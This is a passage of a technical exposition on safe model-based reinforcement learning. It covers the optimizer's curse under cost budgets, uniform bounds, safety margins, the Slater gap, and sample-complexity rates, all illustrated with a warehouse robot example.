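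The same selection occurs when the model's errors are pure noise. Suppose an optimizer compares 1,000 candidate policies with the same true cost, and their predicted costs have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and variance 1. Each prediction is unbiased, but the lowest of the 1,000 is typically about 3.2 below the true cost. If the true cost is 7.2 and the budget is 5, every candidate exceeds the budget, but the one with the lowest prediction will typically have a predicted cost of about 4.

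A bound for a policy fixed in advance does not cover the candidate chosen for its lowest predicted cost. For any single candidate fixed in advance, the true cost is at most 1.64 units above the prediction with 95% confidence. For the chosen candidate, the chance that this holds is $0.95^{1000}$, or less than one in $10^{22}$.

The underestimate is smaller for real candidate policies. Similar policies share much of their error, so there are fewer independent chances for a very low prediction. The candidates' true costs also differ, so a low prediction partly reflects a low true cost. If the true costs were also normally distributed with variance 1, the selected policy's predicted cost would be about 2.3 units too low on average.

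Just as maximizing return favors policies whose return the model overestimates, enforcing a cost budget favors policies whose cost it underestimates, because a risky policy can then appear to meet the budget. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies algorithms that subtract a weighted cost from the return. Whenever the weight is positive, each update pushes the *estimated* cost down, and the resulting underestimates become training targets for other states. In its experiments, a standard algorithm of this kind severely underestimated the cost measured over 100 test episodes and satisfied the constraint poorly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) likewise finds that underestimated costs can lead to too much exploration of unsafe regions. Both papers concern learned estimates of cost-to-go, not learned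 transitions, but optimization favors policies that benefit from errors in either.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or, as in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), the optimizer's curse. One remedy is to evaluate the selected policy on fresh data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does this by reweighting real outcomes that were not used in the optimization. Fresh data help less when they are used to train a second model that evaluates the policy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that the bias can persist even when the optimization and evaluation models are trained on separate data. For example, both models will miss a hazard that neither data set records.

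### Bounds that cover every candidate

Another remedy is a bound that holds for all candidates simultaneously, and therefore for whichever one the optimizer picks. If each of 1,000 bounds fails with probability at most 0.00005, then by the union bound, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. In the example with normal errors, this raises the allowance from 1.64 to 3.89 units. With a million candidates, the allowance would be 5.33 units.

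Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state such a bound for a model estimated from $n$ samples of every state-action pair. In terms of costs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in a finite class $\Pi$ satisfies

$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}.$$

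Here $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of states, actions and policies. The number of policies enters only through its logarithm. For a warehouse with 1,000 states and four actions, a cost gap of at most 1 with 95% confidence requires about 600 million samples per state-action pair for a single policy. This number is so large because of the squared effective horizon. Covering 1,000 policies takes about 940 million samples per pair, or 58% more, and covering all $4^{1000}$ deterministic policies takes about 70 billion.

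The best policy under a constraint may have to randomize. The designer can do this by randomly drawing one of several deterministic policies at the start of each run. The mixture's cost is then a weighted average of those policies' costs, with the same weights in the model and in reality, so a bound on the gap between model and real cost that holds for every deterministic policy also holds for the mixture.

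*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) analyses recorded episodes of $H$ steps, which are more realistic than equal samples of every state-action pair. The number of episodes required is inversely proportional to $d_m$, the smallest nonzero probability with which the data-collecting policy visits any state-action pair at a given step. The following table shows the number of episodes relative to the number required for one fixed policy, for 100 steps and 1,000 states, ignoring constants and logarithms.

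| What the bound covers | Growth with steps $H$ and states $S$ | Relative number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance | $H^2$ | 1 |
| Policies close to the model's optimum | $H^3$ | 100 |
| All deterministic policies | $H^3S$ | 100,000 |
| All policies | $H^4S$ | 10 million |
| All policies, by the original simulation lemma | $H^4S^2$ | 10 billion |

The last row reflects that the original lemma already held uniformly over policies, but used more data than necessary. The result for policies close to the model's optimum needs much less data, but it covers only a single reward without a constraint. A constrained optimum can lie far from the unconstrained one, so the lower data requirement does not carry over directly to the constrained problem.

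All the uniform results also require the data-collecting policy to reach every state that any policy can reach. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a similar coverage condition the minimum for consistent estimates. In a warehouse, this would mean collecting data among workers too.

A smaller policy class loosens these requirements, but it may exclude the best policy. Arumugam and colleagues show that the total loss is at most the loss from restricting the class plus twice the largest prediction error for any policy in it. In random ten-state problems with a true discount of 0.99, planning with an intermediate discount gave the best real returns, and the best planning discount rose with the amount of data. Using a lower discount to shorten the horizon is riskier for a safety cost, because the planner then gives less weight to later harm.

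### Simulators that are wrong in few places

Correcting a simulator can take a lot of real data even if it has only a few mistakes. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) proves this for a simulator that is wrong at a single state-action pair, when the learner does not know which. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with probability above 2/3 using a number of real runs that is polynomial in the number of wrong pairs, the horizon and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of return. In the worst case, the number of runs needed still grows with the number of states.

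Jiang illustrates the problem with a grid in which a wall separates the agent from a reward. The real wall has one gate, which is missing from the simulator. The simulator is wrong only at the gate, but the agent can't use it to find the gate and must try the wall square by square.

His positive results avoid this case by requiring the simulator to be optimistic. Its best return must be at least the best real return, even after any subset of its mistakes is corrected. The learner can then run the simulator's best policy in reality, compare the outcome with the prediction, correct the pairs where they differ, and plan again. The number of real runs grows roughly with the square of the number of wrong pairs, regardless of the number of states. A learner that cannot edit the simulator can end simulated episodes at the wrong pairs, but this may cut off a good route that passes through one of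 them.

Jiang also proves that, even under the optimism condition, no algorithm achieves the same efficiency if the learner collects all its data from real runs without consulting the simulator.

These theorems concern returns, whereas optimism about costs means underestimating them. A simulator that understates the cost of a dangerous route can lead the robot to try it, while overstating the cost of a safe route may make the robot less productive but does not cause a violation. In the shortcut example, Jiang's learner would discover the error by taking the shortcut repeatedly, at an extra cost of about 20 per run.

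### Training a simulator for its policies

Ross and Bagnell bring the training data closer to the policies that will use the model. Their method repeatedly plans in the current model, collects real data, half from the latest policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, and refits the model to all the data. The bound then contains only the density ratio of the comparison policy, and no longer that of the learned policy. The remaining ratio measures how well the exploration data cover good behaviour.

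The iterative method learned to hover a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state, and to fly it through a circular manoeuvre, with every exploration distribution tested. When the model for hovering was learned from a single fixed data source, only one of three sources gave good performance in each test. The iterative method's guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to a random mixture of the policies in it, and does not limit the cost of the policies run during learning.

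Dann and colleagues (2026) make the search for exploitable errors explicit. They choose the model $\hat M$ to minimize its largest error in predicted value over a class of policies:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi\in\Pi}|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|.$$

The inner maximum is over every policy in the class that an optimizer might choose. It is hard to compute directly, but it can be bounded using a second decision problem, the *Error-MDP*, which has the real environment's transitions and whose reward at each step is the model's Wasserstein error. If the cost-to-go has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, the exact identity implies that the gap for any policy is at most $\gamma L_V$ times that policy's return in the Error-MDP. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for the policy with the largest accumulated error, and the data it collects are used to retrain the model.

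The relation holds in only one direction. A policy can accumulate a large model error that affects neither return nor cost, for instance by watching the television static in their example. The search may therefore use real data on harmless model errors.

In experiments on five simulated control systems, the initial data under-represented difficult regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. Compared with ordinary training on those data, the method reduced prediction error in the difficult regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, it raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but lowered the error in the difficult regions from 0.178 to 0.081. A developer who looked only at average error would therefore have chosen the ordinarily trained model, despite its larger error in the difficult regions.

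Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely in the learned simulators and then tested them in the original environments. Policies trained with their method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. The comparison simulators, trained on data from a return-maximizing policy, failed on three. Both methods used a million steps in the original environment, and the tests measured return with no limit on cost. In the warehouse, a policy that seeks out model errors would head for the shortcut, so the developer would have to collect the data with no workers present.

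## What the bounds guarantee about the constraint

The bounds so far limit the cost gap, but a designer with a budget needs a limit on the true cost. The second limit follows from the first by one line of algebra, but the bound must then hold for more than one policy, and staying within the budget reduces the return somewhat.

### The violation bound

Let $\Pi$ contain every policy that the optimizer could return, and let $\Delta_C$ be a number for which

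$$|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)|\le\Delta_C\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

If the optimizer returns a policy $\hat\pi$ whose predicted cost is within the budget $d$, then

$$J_C(\hat\pi)\le\hat J_C(\hat\pi)+\Delta_C\le d+\Delta_C.$$

The true cost exceeds the budget $d$ by at most $\Delta_C$. To rule out any excess, a designer can lower the budget in the model to $d-\Delta_C$. The true cost is then at most $(d-\Delta_C)+\Delta_C=d$. The reduction $\Delta_C$ is the safety margin.

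The bound must hold for every policy in $\Pi$ because the proof applies it to $\hat\pi$, which the optimizer picked partly for its low predicted cost. The standard and tight bounds hold for every policy. If a bound covers only some policies, the designer can restrict the optimizer to those.

The planner can add its own error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) uses an iterative planner that may exceed the model's budget by a small amount $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, so the margin has to be at least $\Delta_C+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

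For the warehouse robot, whose model has a maximum one-step error of 0.01, the tight bound gives $\Delta_C=49.75$. With a budget of 5, the true cost of a policy that meets the budget in the model is at most 54.75. To guarantee a true cost of 5, the designer would have to lower the model's budget to −44.75, which no policy can meet.

### What the margin costs in return

A lower budget excludes some policies that are in fact safe, possibly including the best one. How much return this costs depends on how much room the constraint leaves. The Slater gap $\zeta$ measures that room as the distance between the budget and the cost of the safest policy:

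$$\zeta=d-\min_\pi J_C(\pi).$$

The budget is 5, so if the robot can avoid all cost by staying in its parking bay, then $\zeta=5$. The gap cannot be larger, because costs are never negative.

To bound the loss, start from the truly best policy $\pi^*$, which costs at most $d$, and mix it with the safest policy. The mixed policy $\pi_\alpha$ has the occupancy $(1-\alpha)\mu^*+\alpha\mu^{\text{safe}}$, which the robot can realize by following the safest policy in a random share $\alpha$ of its runs. Expected cost is linear in occupancy, so

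$$J_C(\pi_\alpha)\le(1-\alpha)\,d+\alpha\,(d-\zeta)=d-\alpha\zeta.$$

The model may overestimate this cost by up to $\Delta_C$, so the mixed policy's predicted cost is at most $d-\alpha\zeta+\Delta_C$. This is within the lowered budget $d-\Delta_C$ if $\alpha\zeta\ge2\Delta_C$. The smallest share that guarantees this is $\alpha=2\Delta_C/\zeta$. A share cannot exceed 1, so the argument works only if $2\Delta_C\le\zeta$.

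If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, switching to the safest policy in a share $\alpha$ of the runs loses at most $\alpha\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The policy that the optimizer returns does at least as well in the model as $\pi_\alpha$. Let $\Delta_R$ bound the gap in return in the same way as $\Delta_C$ bounds the gap in cost. Moving from the model to reality then costs at most $\Delta_R$ for each of the two policies, and

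$$J_R(\hat\pi)\ge J_R(\pi^*)-2\Delta_R-\frac{2\Delta_C}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the robot with $\zeta=5$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, the largest possible return is 100. Its transition error gives the same bound for return and cost, so $\Delta_R=\Delta_C$.

| $\Delta_C$ | One-step error, by the tight bound | Share of runs with the safest policy | Largest loss of return |
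|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.00026 | 100% | 105 |
| 1 | 0.00010 | 40% | 42 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 4% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.4% | 0.42 |

A model may therefore be accurate enough to keep the robot within its budget without providing a useful guarantee of how well the robot does its task. With a margin of 1, the constraint holds, but the robot might lose 42% of the possible return.

The loss from the margin can be that large. Suppose a robot can either work, which earns 100 at a cost of 5, or park, which earns 0 at a cost of 0. The model overstates both costs by 1, predicting 6 and 1. With the budget lowered to 4, the robot can work in at most 60% of its runs, so it earns 40 less on average than if it always worked.

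Most robots have alternatives between working at full speed and parking, such as a slower route, and these reduce the return lost to the margin. Vaswani and colleagues express this loss using the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$, the return that the best policy in the model would gain per unit of extra budget. Raising the model's budget from $d-\Delta_C$ to $d+\Delta_C$ increases its best predicted return by at most $2\Delta_C\lambda^*$, and the truly best policy always fits the larger budget. The term $2\Delta_C\lambda^*$ can therefore replace the last term of the bound above. The designer can compute $\lambda^*$ from the model. If $\lambda^*=2$, a margin of 1 reduces return by at most 4 rather than 40.

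### When the Slater gap is too small

If $\zeta$ is smaller than $2\Delta_C$, even the safest policy may have a predicted cost above the lowered budget. Suppose workers are everywhere and the safest policy has a true cost of 3.5, so $\zeta=1.5$. With $\Delta_C=1$, the model may predict a cost of 4.5 for this policy, while the lowered budget is 4. The planner may then find no policy within the lowered budget, although safe policies exist.

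It may also find one if the model underestimates some policy's cost. That policy is still safe, because the proof of safety does not use $\zeta$, but the bound on the lost return no longer holds. A small Slater gap therefore does not make the margin unsafe, but it can result in a policy with poor return or no policy at all.

The designer can check this in advance by minimizing the predicted cost. The predicted minimum is within $\Delta_C$ of the true minimum, so the estimate of $\zeta$ computed from it is within $\Delta_C$ of the true $\zeta$. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of 2 using extra samples, and the number of extra samples grows as $1/\zeta^2$.

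HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, point out that a learned model may have no feasible policy even when the designer keeps the original budget. They let the planner choose both the policy and the transition probabilities, from all values consistent with the data. The true probabilities are very likely among these values, so a feasible choice very likely exists. However, the chosen policy may violate the constraint, because the planner may pick probabilities under which a policy that exceeds the budget appears to meet it.

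### A budget makes the bound useless sooner

Without a constraint, a bound $\Delta_C$ on the cost gap is informative if it is smaller than the largest possible cost, which is 100 for the robot. With a budget $d$, the bound can certify a policy only if $\Delta_C$ is at most $d$, because the policy's predicted cost must be at most $d-\Delta_C$ and cannot be negative.

This gives a test that the designer can run before training anything. Let $C_{\max}=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ be the largest possible cost, and let $g$ be the gap that the designer can afford. If the model predicts the cost of each step exactly, the tight bound is at most $g$ when

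$$\epsilon_P\le\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{g}{C_{\max}-g}.$$

Even at $g=5$, the largest possible value, certifying a policy requires a one-step error of at most about 0.0005. The policy with a predicted cost of 4 leaves $g=1$, which requires an error of at most about 0.0001. The robot's model has an error of 0.01, about a hundred times too large to certify that policy.

A better proof could not relax the first of these limits. The earlier example, in which the robot slips into the busy aisle but its model does not include that possibility, attains the tight bound with a predicted cost of exactly 0.

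Stricter budgets make the test harder to pass:

| Budget (largest possible cost 100) | Largest one-step error that can certify any policy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.00053 |
| 1 | 0.00010 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The robot's model would be just accurate enough if the robot were allowed to spend half of all discounted time within reach of a worker. The more harmful each costly step is, the smaller the budget will be, and the more accurate the model must be for the bound to be useful.

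A policy that fails the test may still be safe. The designer can repeat the test with the $\Delta_C$ from a bound that uses more than the maximum transition error, such as the Wasserstein bound for a robot that corrects its course. The designer can also replace the fixed margin with a penalty that depends on which states the policy visits.

### How much data a guarantee needs

When a model comes from data, more samples reduce $\Delta_C$. Vaswani and colleagues determine how many samples a constrained problem needs, up to constants and logarithms. They assume a *generative model*, a sampler that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. Their constraint sets a minimum for a second reward instead of a maximum for a cost, which changes only the signs.

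They distinguish two goals. Both require a return within $\epsilon$ of the best possible under the constraint. *Relaxed feasibility* allows the true cost to exceed the budget by up to $\epsilon$, while *strict feasibility* allows no excess. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total numbers of samples are of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\ \text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{(strict)}.$$

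The relaxed rate equals the best possible rate for a problem with no constraint. To achieve it, the designer *raises* the model's budget by $\frac38\epsilon$, so that the best policy for the true problem stays feasible in the model despite the sampling error. The planner may exceed this raised budget by $\frac14\epsilon$, and the cost in the model may be $\frac38\epsilon$ below the true cost. These three amounts add up to the permitted violation of $\epsilon$. The rate does not depend on $\zeta$ because the planner's policy does not have to be mixed with the safest policy.

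Strict feasibility requires a margin, and each unit of margin can reduce the return by up to about $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. Keeping this loss within $\epsilon$ limits the margin to order $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the model has to predict costs to that accuracy. For the robot with $\zeta=5$, the factor $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is 0.05, so the predictions must be 20 times as accurate as for relaxed feasibility. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples so, ignoring constants, the robot needs about 400 times as much data to guarantee no violation as to guarantee a small one.

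In general, this ratio is $(C_{\max}/\zeta)^2$ for costs of at most 1. Because $\zeta$ cannot exceed the budget, a budget of 5% of the largest cost makes the ratio at least 400, and a budget of 1% makes it at least 10,000.

No algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues prove this with a family of environments that are identical except for one transition probability at an unknown state-action pair. The difference changes a policy's cost by only about $\epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, but it determines whether the best policy is feasible. An algorithm that has not detected the difference must either risk a violation or lose more than $\epsilon$ of return. The resulting lower bound matches the strict rate when the discount factor is close to 1 and $\epsilon$ is small.

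### Why the lemma asks for too much data

Applying the simulation lemma directly gives much worse rates. With $n$ samples of each state-action pair, the total variation error is of order $\sqrt{S/n}$, and the lemma multiplies it by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Keeping the cost gap within $\epsilon$ then requires $n$ of order $S/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ per pair, or $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ in total. This exceeds the relaxed rate by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100,000 for a warehouse with 1,000 states and a discount of 0.99.

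The earlier variance argument for long horizons reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 100. For the robot, the next state's cost-to-go typically has a standard deviation of at most about 10, while the lemma allows for 100 at every step. Ignoring the factor of $S$, a cost gap of 1 then requires about a million samples per pair instead of 100 million.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use this argument for tasks of fixed length, but they bound the gap for every policy at once and so keep the extra factor of $S$. Vaswani and colleagues remove it by limiting which policies their planner can return. The planner subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and solves the resulting unconstrained problem. It then raises $\lambda$ if the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of all the policies.

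The Lagrange multiplier is chosen from a finite grid, and each value has one best policy in the model, so the set $\Pi$ of possible policies is small. These policies depend on the sampled data, so a simple concentration bound would not normally apply. A tiny random change to the rewards solves this by ensuring that the best action in each state beats the others by a minimum gap. For any state-action pair, the planner's policy then very probably belongs to a short list that does not depend on that pair's samples, and a union bound over the list is enough. This requires much less data than a bound covering all policies.

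The table below compares sample counts for $S=1{,}000$, a discount of 0.99, $\zeta=5$ and equal $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The strict entries in the first two rows combine each bound with the safety margin derived above.

| Analysis | Small violation allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma, every policy | 100,000 | 40 million |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, every policy | 1,000 | 400,000 |
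| Vaswani and colleagues, the planner's policies | 1 | 400 |

### Linear models, several constraints and average cost

Three papers from 2025 extend these rates, and the price of strictness keeps the same form in each.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) handles problems with too many states to enumerate by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of $k$ known features. The relaxed rate is of order $k^2/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ and the strict rate $k^2/((1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$, regardless of the number of states. The algorithm does not build a model in the usual sense, by estimating transition probabilities, but it needs a margin for the same reason. It tightens the constraint by $4f$, where $f$ is the larger of its planning and evaluation errors. It requires $f\le\zeta/6$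 and loses at most $16f/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ of return.

A warehouse may also have several constraints, such as limits on time near workers, battery use and noise. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the method of Vaswani and colleagues to $m$ constraints. The relaxed rate grows by a factor of $m$ and the strict rate by $m^3$, so ten constraints require 10 times as much data in the relaxed case and 1,000 times as much in the strict case. Part of the growth comes from the grid of Lagrange multipliers, which now has $m$ dimensions.

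In the relaxed case, the sample requirement need not grow linearly with the number of constraints. In the bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, the number of constraints appears only inside a logarithm. For 1,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, going from one constraint to ten raises their sample requirement by about 7%. However, their bound has an extra factor of $S$, so it is smaller than the linear bound only when there are more constraints than states.

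Without a discount, a robot that runs indefinitely can have a limit on its average cost per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) gives rates of order $SA(B+H)/\epsilon^2$ and $SA(B+H)/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for this case. $H$ bounds how much the starting state can change the long-run total reward or cost, and $B$ bounds the expected time before the system settles into the states it keeps revisiting. The upper bounds require an additional assumption about variances, and the part of the lower bound that contains $B$ applies only to algorithms that sample every pair equally often. The gap $\zeta$ is now a cost per step. A budget of 5% of all steps makes $\zeta$ at most 0.05, and at that value the ratio between the two rates, $1/\zeta^2$, is again 400.

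### Single runs

A guarantee on expected cost barely restricts the cost of a single run. A policy certified for a budget of 5 may exceed it in 99% of runs, costing 5.05 in those and nothing in the rest. By Markov's inequality, at most 10% of runs can cost 50 or more, and at most 5% can cost the full 100. To guarantee by the same inequality that at most 1% of runs cost 20 or more, the designer would need a budget of 0.2. Certifying any policy for that budget requires a one-step error of about 0.00002.

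The mixtures that these algorithms return can make the problem worse. Wei and colleagues draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it forever. If half the draws give a policy that costs an average of 0.10 per step and the rest give one that costs 0, the expected cost is 0.05, which meets the budget. But half of the robots exceed the budget for as long as they run.

The confidence level in the sample-complexity results refers to the sampling of the data, not to individual runs. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability has a 5% chance of failing because the sampled data were misleading. If it fails, every robot trained on those data may exceed the budget in expectation.

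### The cost of learning

With a generative model, the algorithm can draw as many samples of a dangerous action as it requests, and the theorems exclude any cost incurred while collecting them. If the samples come from the real warehouse, the robot has to try every action next to workers, perhaps a million times. If they come from a simulator, the "true" cost in the theorem is the simulator's cost, and the designer still has to add the simulator's own error to $\Delta_C$.

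*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) limits the cost during learning, over $K$ episodes of fixed length. Earlier algorithms limited both the total lost return and the total excess cost to order $\sqrt K$. If the agent knows a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, it can, with high probability, keep the expected cost of *every* episode within the budget, while the total lost return still grows only as $\sqrt K$.

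The agent achieves this by adding to each predicted cost a margin that shrinks with the number of visits to that state-action pair. It follows the known safe policy until that policy's inflated cost drops below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. It then chooses among all policies whose inflated cost is within the budget. Rarely tried actions also receive a reward bonus, since their inflated costs would otherwise deter the agent from ever exploring them. The lost return is inversely proportional to the distance between the safe policy's cost and the budget, which serves as the Slater gap.

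The guarantee takes a very long time to become useful. For a task of 100 steps with 1,000 states, four actions, a constraint budget of 5 and a safe policy that uses none of it, the robot would follow its safe policy for about $10^{15}$ episodes under the published formulas.

If the agent knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues guarantee that the total excess never exceeds a constant, however long the agent learns. This total is summed over episodes, so costs below the budget offset costs above it. With a budget of 5 per episode, a robot whose expected cost is 10 in each of its first 500 episodes and 0 in each of the next 500 ends with a total excess of 0.

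*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) sets a limit on the cost of each state and adds up the excess at every step the agent actually takes. Steps below the limit count as zero, so they cannot offset steps above it. A feasible policy must never enter a state above the limit, or a state from which every action has some chance of leading to one, such as a robot approaching a blind corner too fast to stop.

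Xiong and colleagues' algorithm treats every state as safe until it has evidence that the state is unsafe. Its total excess above the limit in $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{ST}$, apart from a term that does not depend on $T$, so the average excess per step approaches zero. They prove that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the worst case. Without prior knowledge, the agent cannot avoid all excess, because it can discover an unsafe state only by entering it. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount, the total excess stays below a constant.

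| Result | What the agent knows in advance | What the guarantee limits | Can cheap periods offset costly ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero violation | A strictly safe policy | Expected cost of every episode | Only within an episode and between runs |
| Bounded violation | That such a policy exists, and its cost | Total excess of expected costs | Yes, also between episodes |
| Step-wise violation | That some policy avoids all unsafe states | Excess at every step taken | No |

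A simulation lemma cannot show that a policy is feasible in the step-wise sense, because its bound on the failure probability is above zero whenever the model has any error. To rule out failure, the designer has to know which transitions are possible at all. A model can omit a one-in-a-million transition into a worker's path and still have a total variation error of only one in a million at that point.

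## Why the bounds are often vacuous in practice

The warehouse robot's model is about a hundred times too inaccurate for the tight bound to certify its policy, even though the policy may be safe. One reason is that the one-step error leaves out most of the facts that determine the cost gap. The other is that in a system with many variables, a developer usually cannot estimate the one-step error accurately enough for the bound to be useful.

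### Errors that change nothing

Suppose a robot reaches a junction at every step and enters the left or the right aisle with equal probability. Its model gives the left aisle a probability of 0.6, so the transition error is 0.1 at every step. If both aisles have the same cost-to-go, the model still predicts the cost exactly. For this transition error, the standard bound on the error in predicted cost is 990, and the tight bound is 90.8 out of a possible 100.

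Lobel and Parr proved that their bound is tight, so a better derivation cannot lower it while the maximum error is its only input, but more information can. If the designer knows, for example, that cost-to-go differs by at most 1 between any two states, the standard bound falls from 990 to 9.9.

The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose there are 100 junctions, and at each one the model shifts 0.01 of probability between two aisles whose cost-to-go differs by 1. If every error understates the cost, the predicted cost is too low by 1, ignoring the discount. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, they typically add up to about 0.1. A bound based on total variation has to allow for the full 1, because total variation is the same whichever way the probability shifts.

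The bounds remain loose even when their inputs are known. Timor and colleagues tested them with known Lipschitz constants and each model's actual one-step errors, and the median bound was still about 65 times the actual gap.

### Total variation cannot be read off samples

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the total variation distance, but testing an event gives only a lower bound, because the distance is the largest difference in probability over all events. If the robot comes within reach of a worker in 2% of real transitions and 1% of simulated ones, the distance is at least 0.01, but it could be far larger if the probability of some untested event differs more.

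Comparing whole states does not help in a large system. A state with 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, can take about $10^{48}$ values. Two samples of a million states each, drawn from the same uniform distribution, would almost certainly have no state in common, so the distance between the observed frequencies would be 1 although the true distance is 0.

Pinsker's inequality offers a way round this, because it limits total variation to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. But total variation never exceeds 1, so the inequality excludes nothing once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Useful limits require a far smaller divergence:

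| Limit on total variation | Largest divergence that guarantees it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 nats |
| 0.16 | 0.05 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 nats |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000002 nats |

The warehouse robot needs a model about as accurate as the one in the last row. Even a developer who had such a model could rarely confirm its accuracy, because the log loss also includes the unknown entropy of the real transitions.

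The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality bounds total variation by $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, which stays below 1 for every finite divergence. At 2 nats it gives 0.93, which is hardly more useful than the trivial bound of 1. A large divergence also doesn't prove that the total variation is large. If a transition has a probability of 0.01 in the real system and 0 in the model, the divergence is infinite, but the total variation may be only 0.01.

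### A margin that training data cannot supply

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) tried to apply the lemma to a trained system. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents inside a world model, a learned simulator that compresses each agent's observations into an internal state and predicts costs. The agents improve their policy on 14-step simulated runs, which the paper calls imagination.

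Training in imagination saves real interactions. On the median StarCraft task, the stronger of two comparison methods without a world model needed 10 to 20 times as many to match CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. But with 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 nonzero cost limits on StarCraft losses and none of the zero limits.

To explain how real and imagined costs can differ, the paper derives a version of the exact identity for 14 steps:

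$$J_{C,14}(\pi)-\hat J_{C,14}(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{13}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

$B_c(t)$ is the average amount by which the real cost at step $t$ exceeds the predicted cost. $B_V(t)$ is the average error in the model's cost-to-go that results from predicting the wrong next state. Both averages are over the states the real system visits. The identity holds even if the compressed states have lost some of the history that predicts the future.

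Let $\epsilon_c$ be a limit on the size of $B_c(t)$ at every step, and $\epsilon_P$ a limit on the average total variation error at every step. With a discount of 0.99, the cost gap is then at most

$$13.1\,\epsilon_c+83.2\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P.$$

The factor 13.1 is the sum of the 14 discount weights, and 83.2 is the sum of the same weights multiplied by the step number. The largest possible gap is $13.1\,c_{\max}$, so the margin is vacuous when $\epsilon_P$ exceeds 0.16. (The tight bound for a maximum error of 0.16 would be 58% of the largest possible gap.)

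To certify a policy, the margin has to be much smaller still. In one task, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot incurs a cost at each step where it exceeds a speed limit. The budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode is about 0.33 per 14-step window. Error in the cost predictions, which averages at most about 0.004 per step, takes up 0.05 of that. To certify any policy, $\epsilon_P$ would therefore have to be below about 0.003.

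The error can also grow with team size. Shmueli and Shperberg show that $\epsilon_P$ is at most the sum of the agents' individual errors plus a term for correlations between them. For a team of eight with individual errors of 0.02, the sum alone is 0.16.

The correlation term arises because the model predicts each agent's next state separately. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door and exactly one goes through, each with probability 0.5. A model that predicts the robots independently assigns probability 0.25 to both going through at once. Its total variation error for the pair is 0.5, even though its prediction for each robot is exact.

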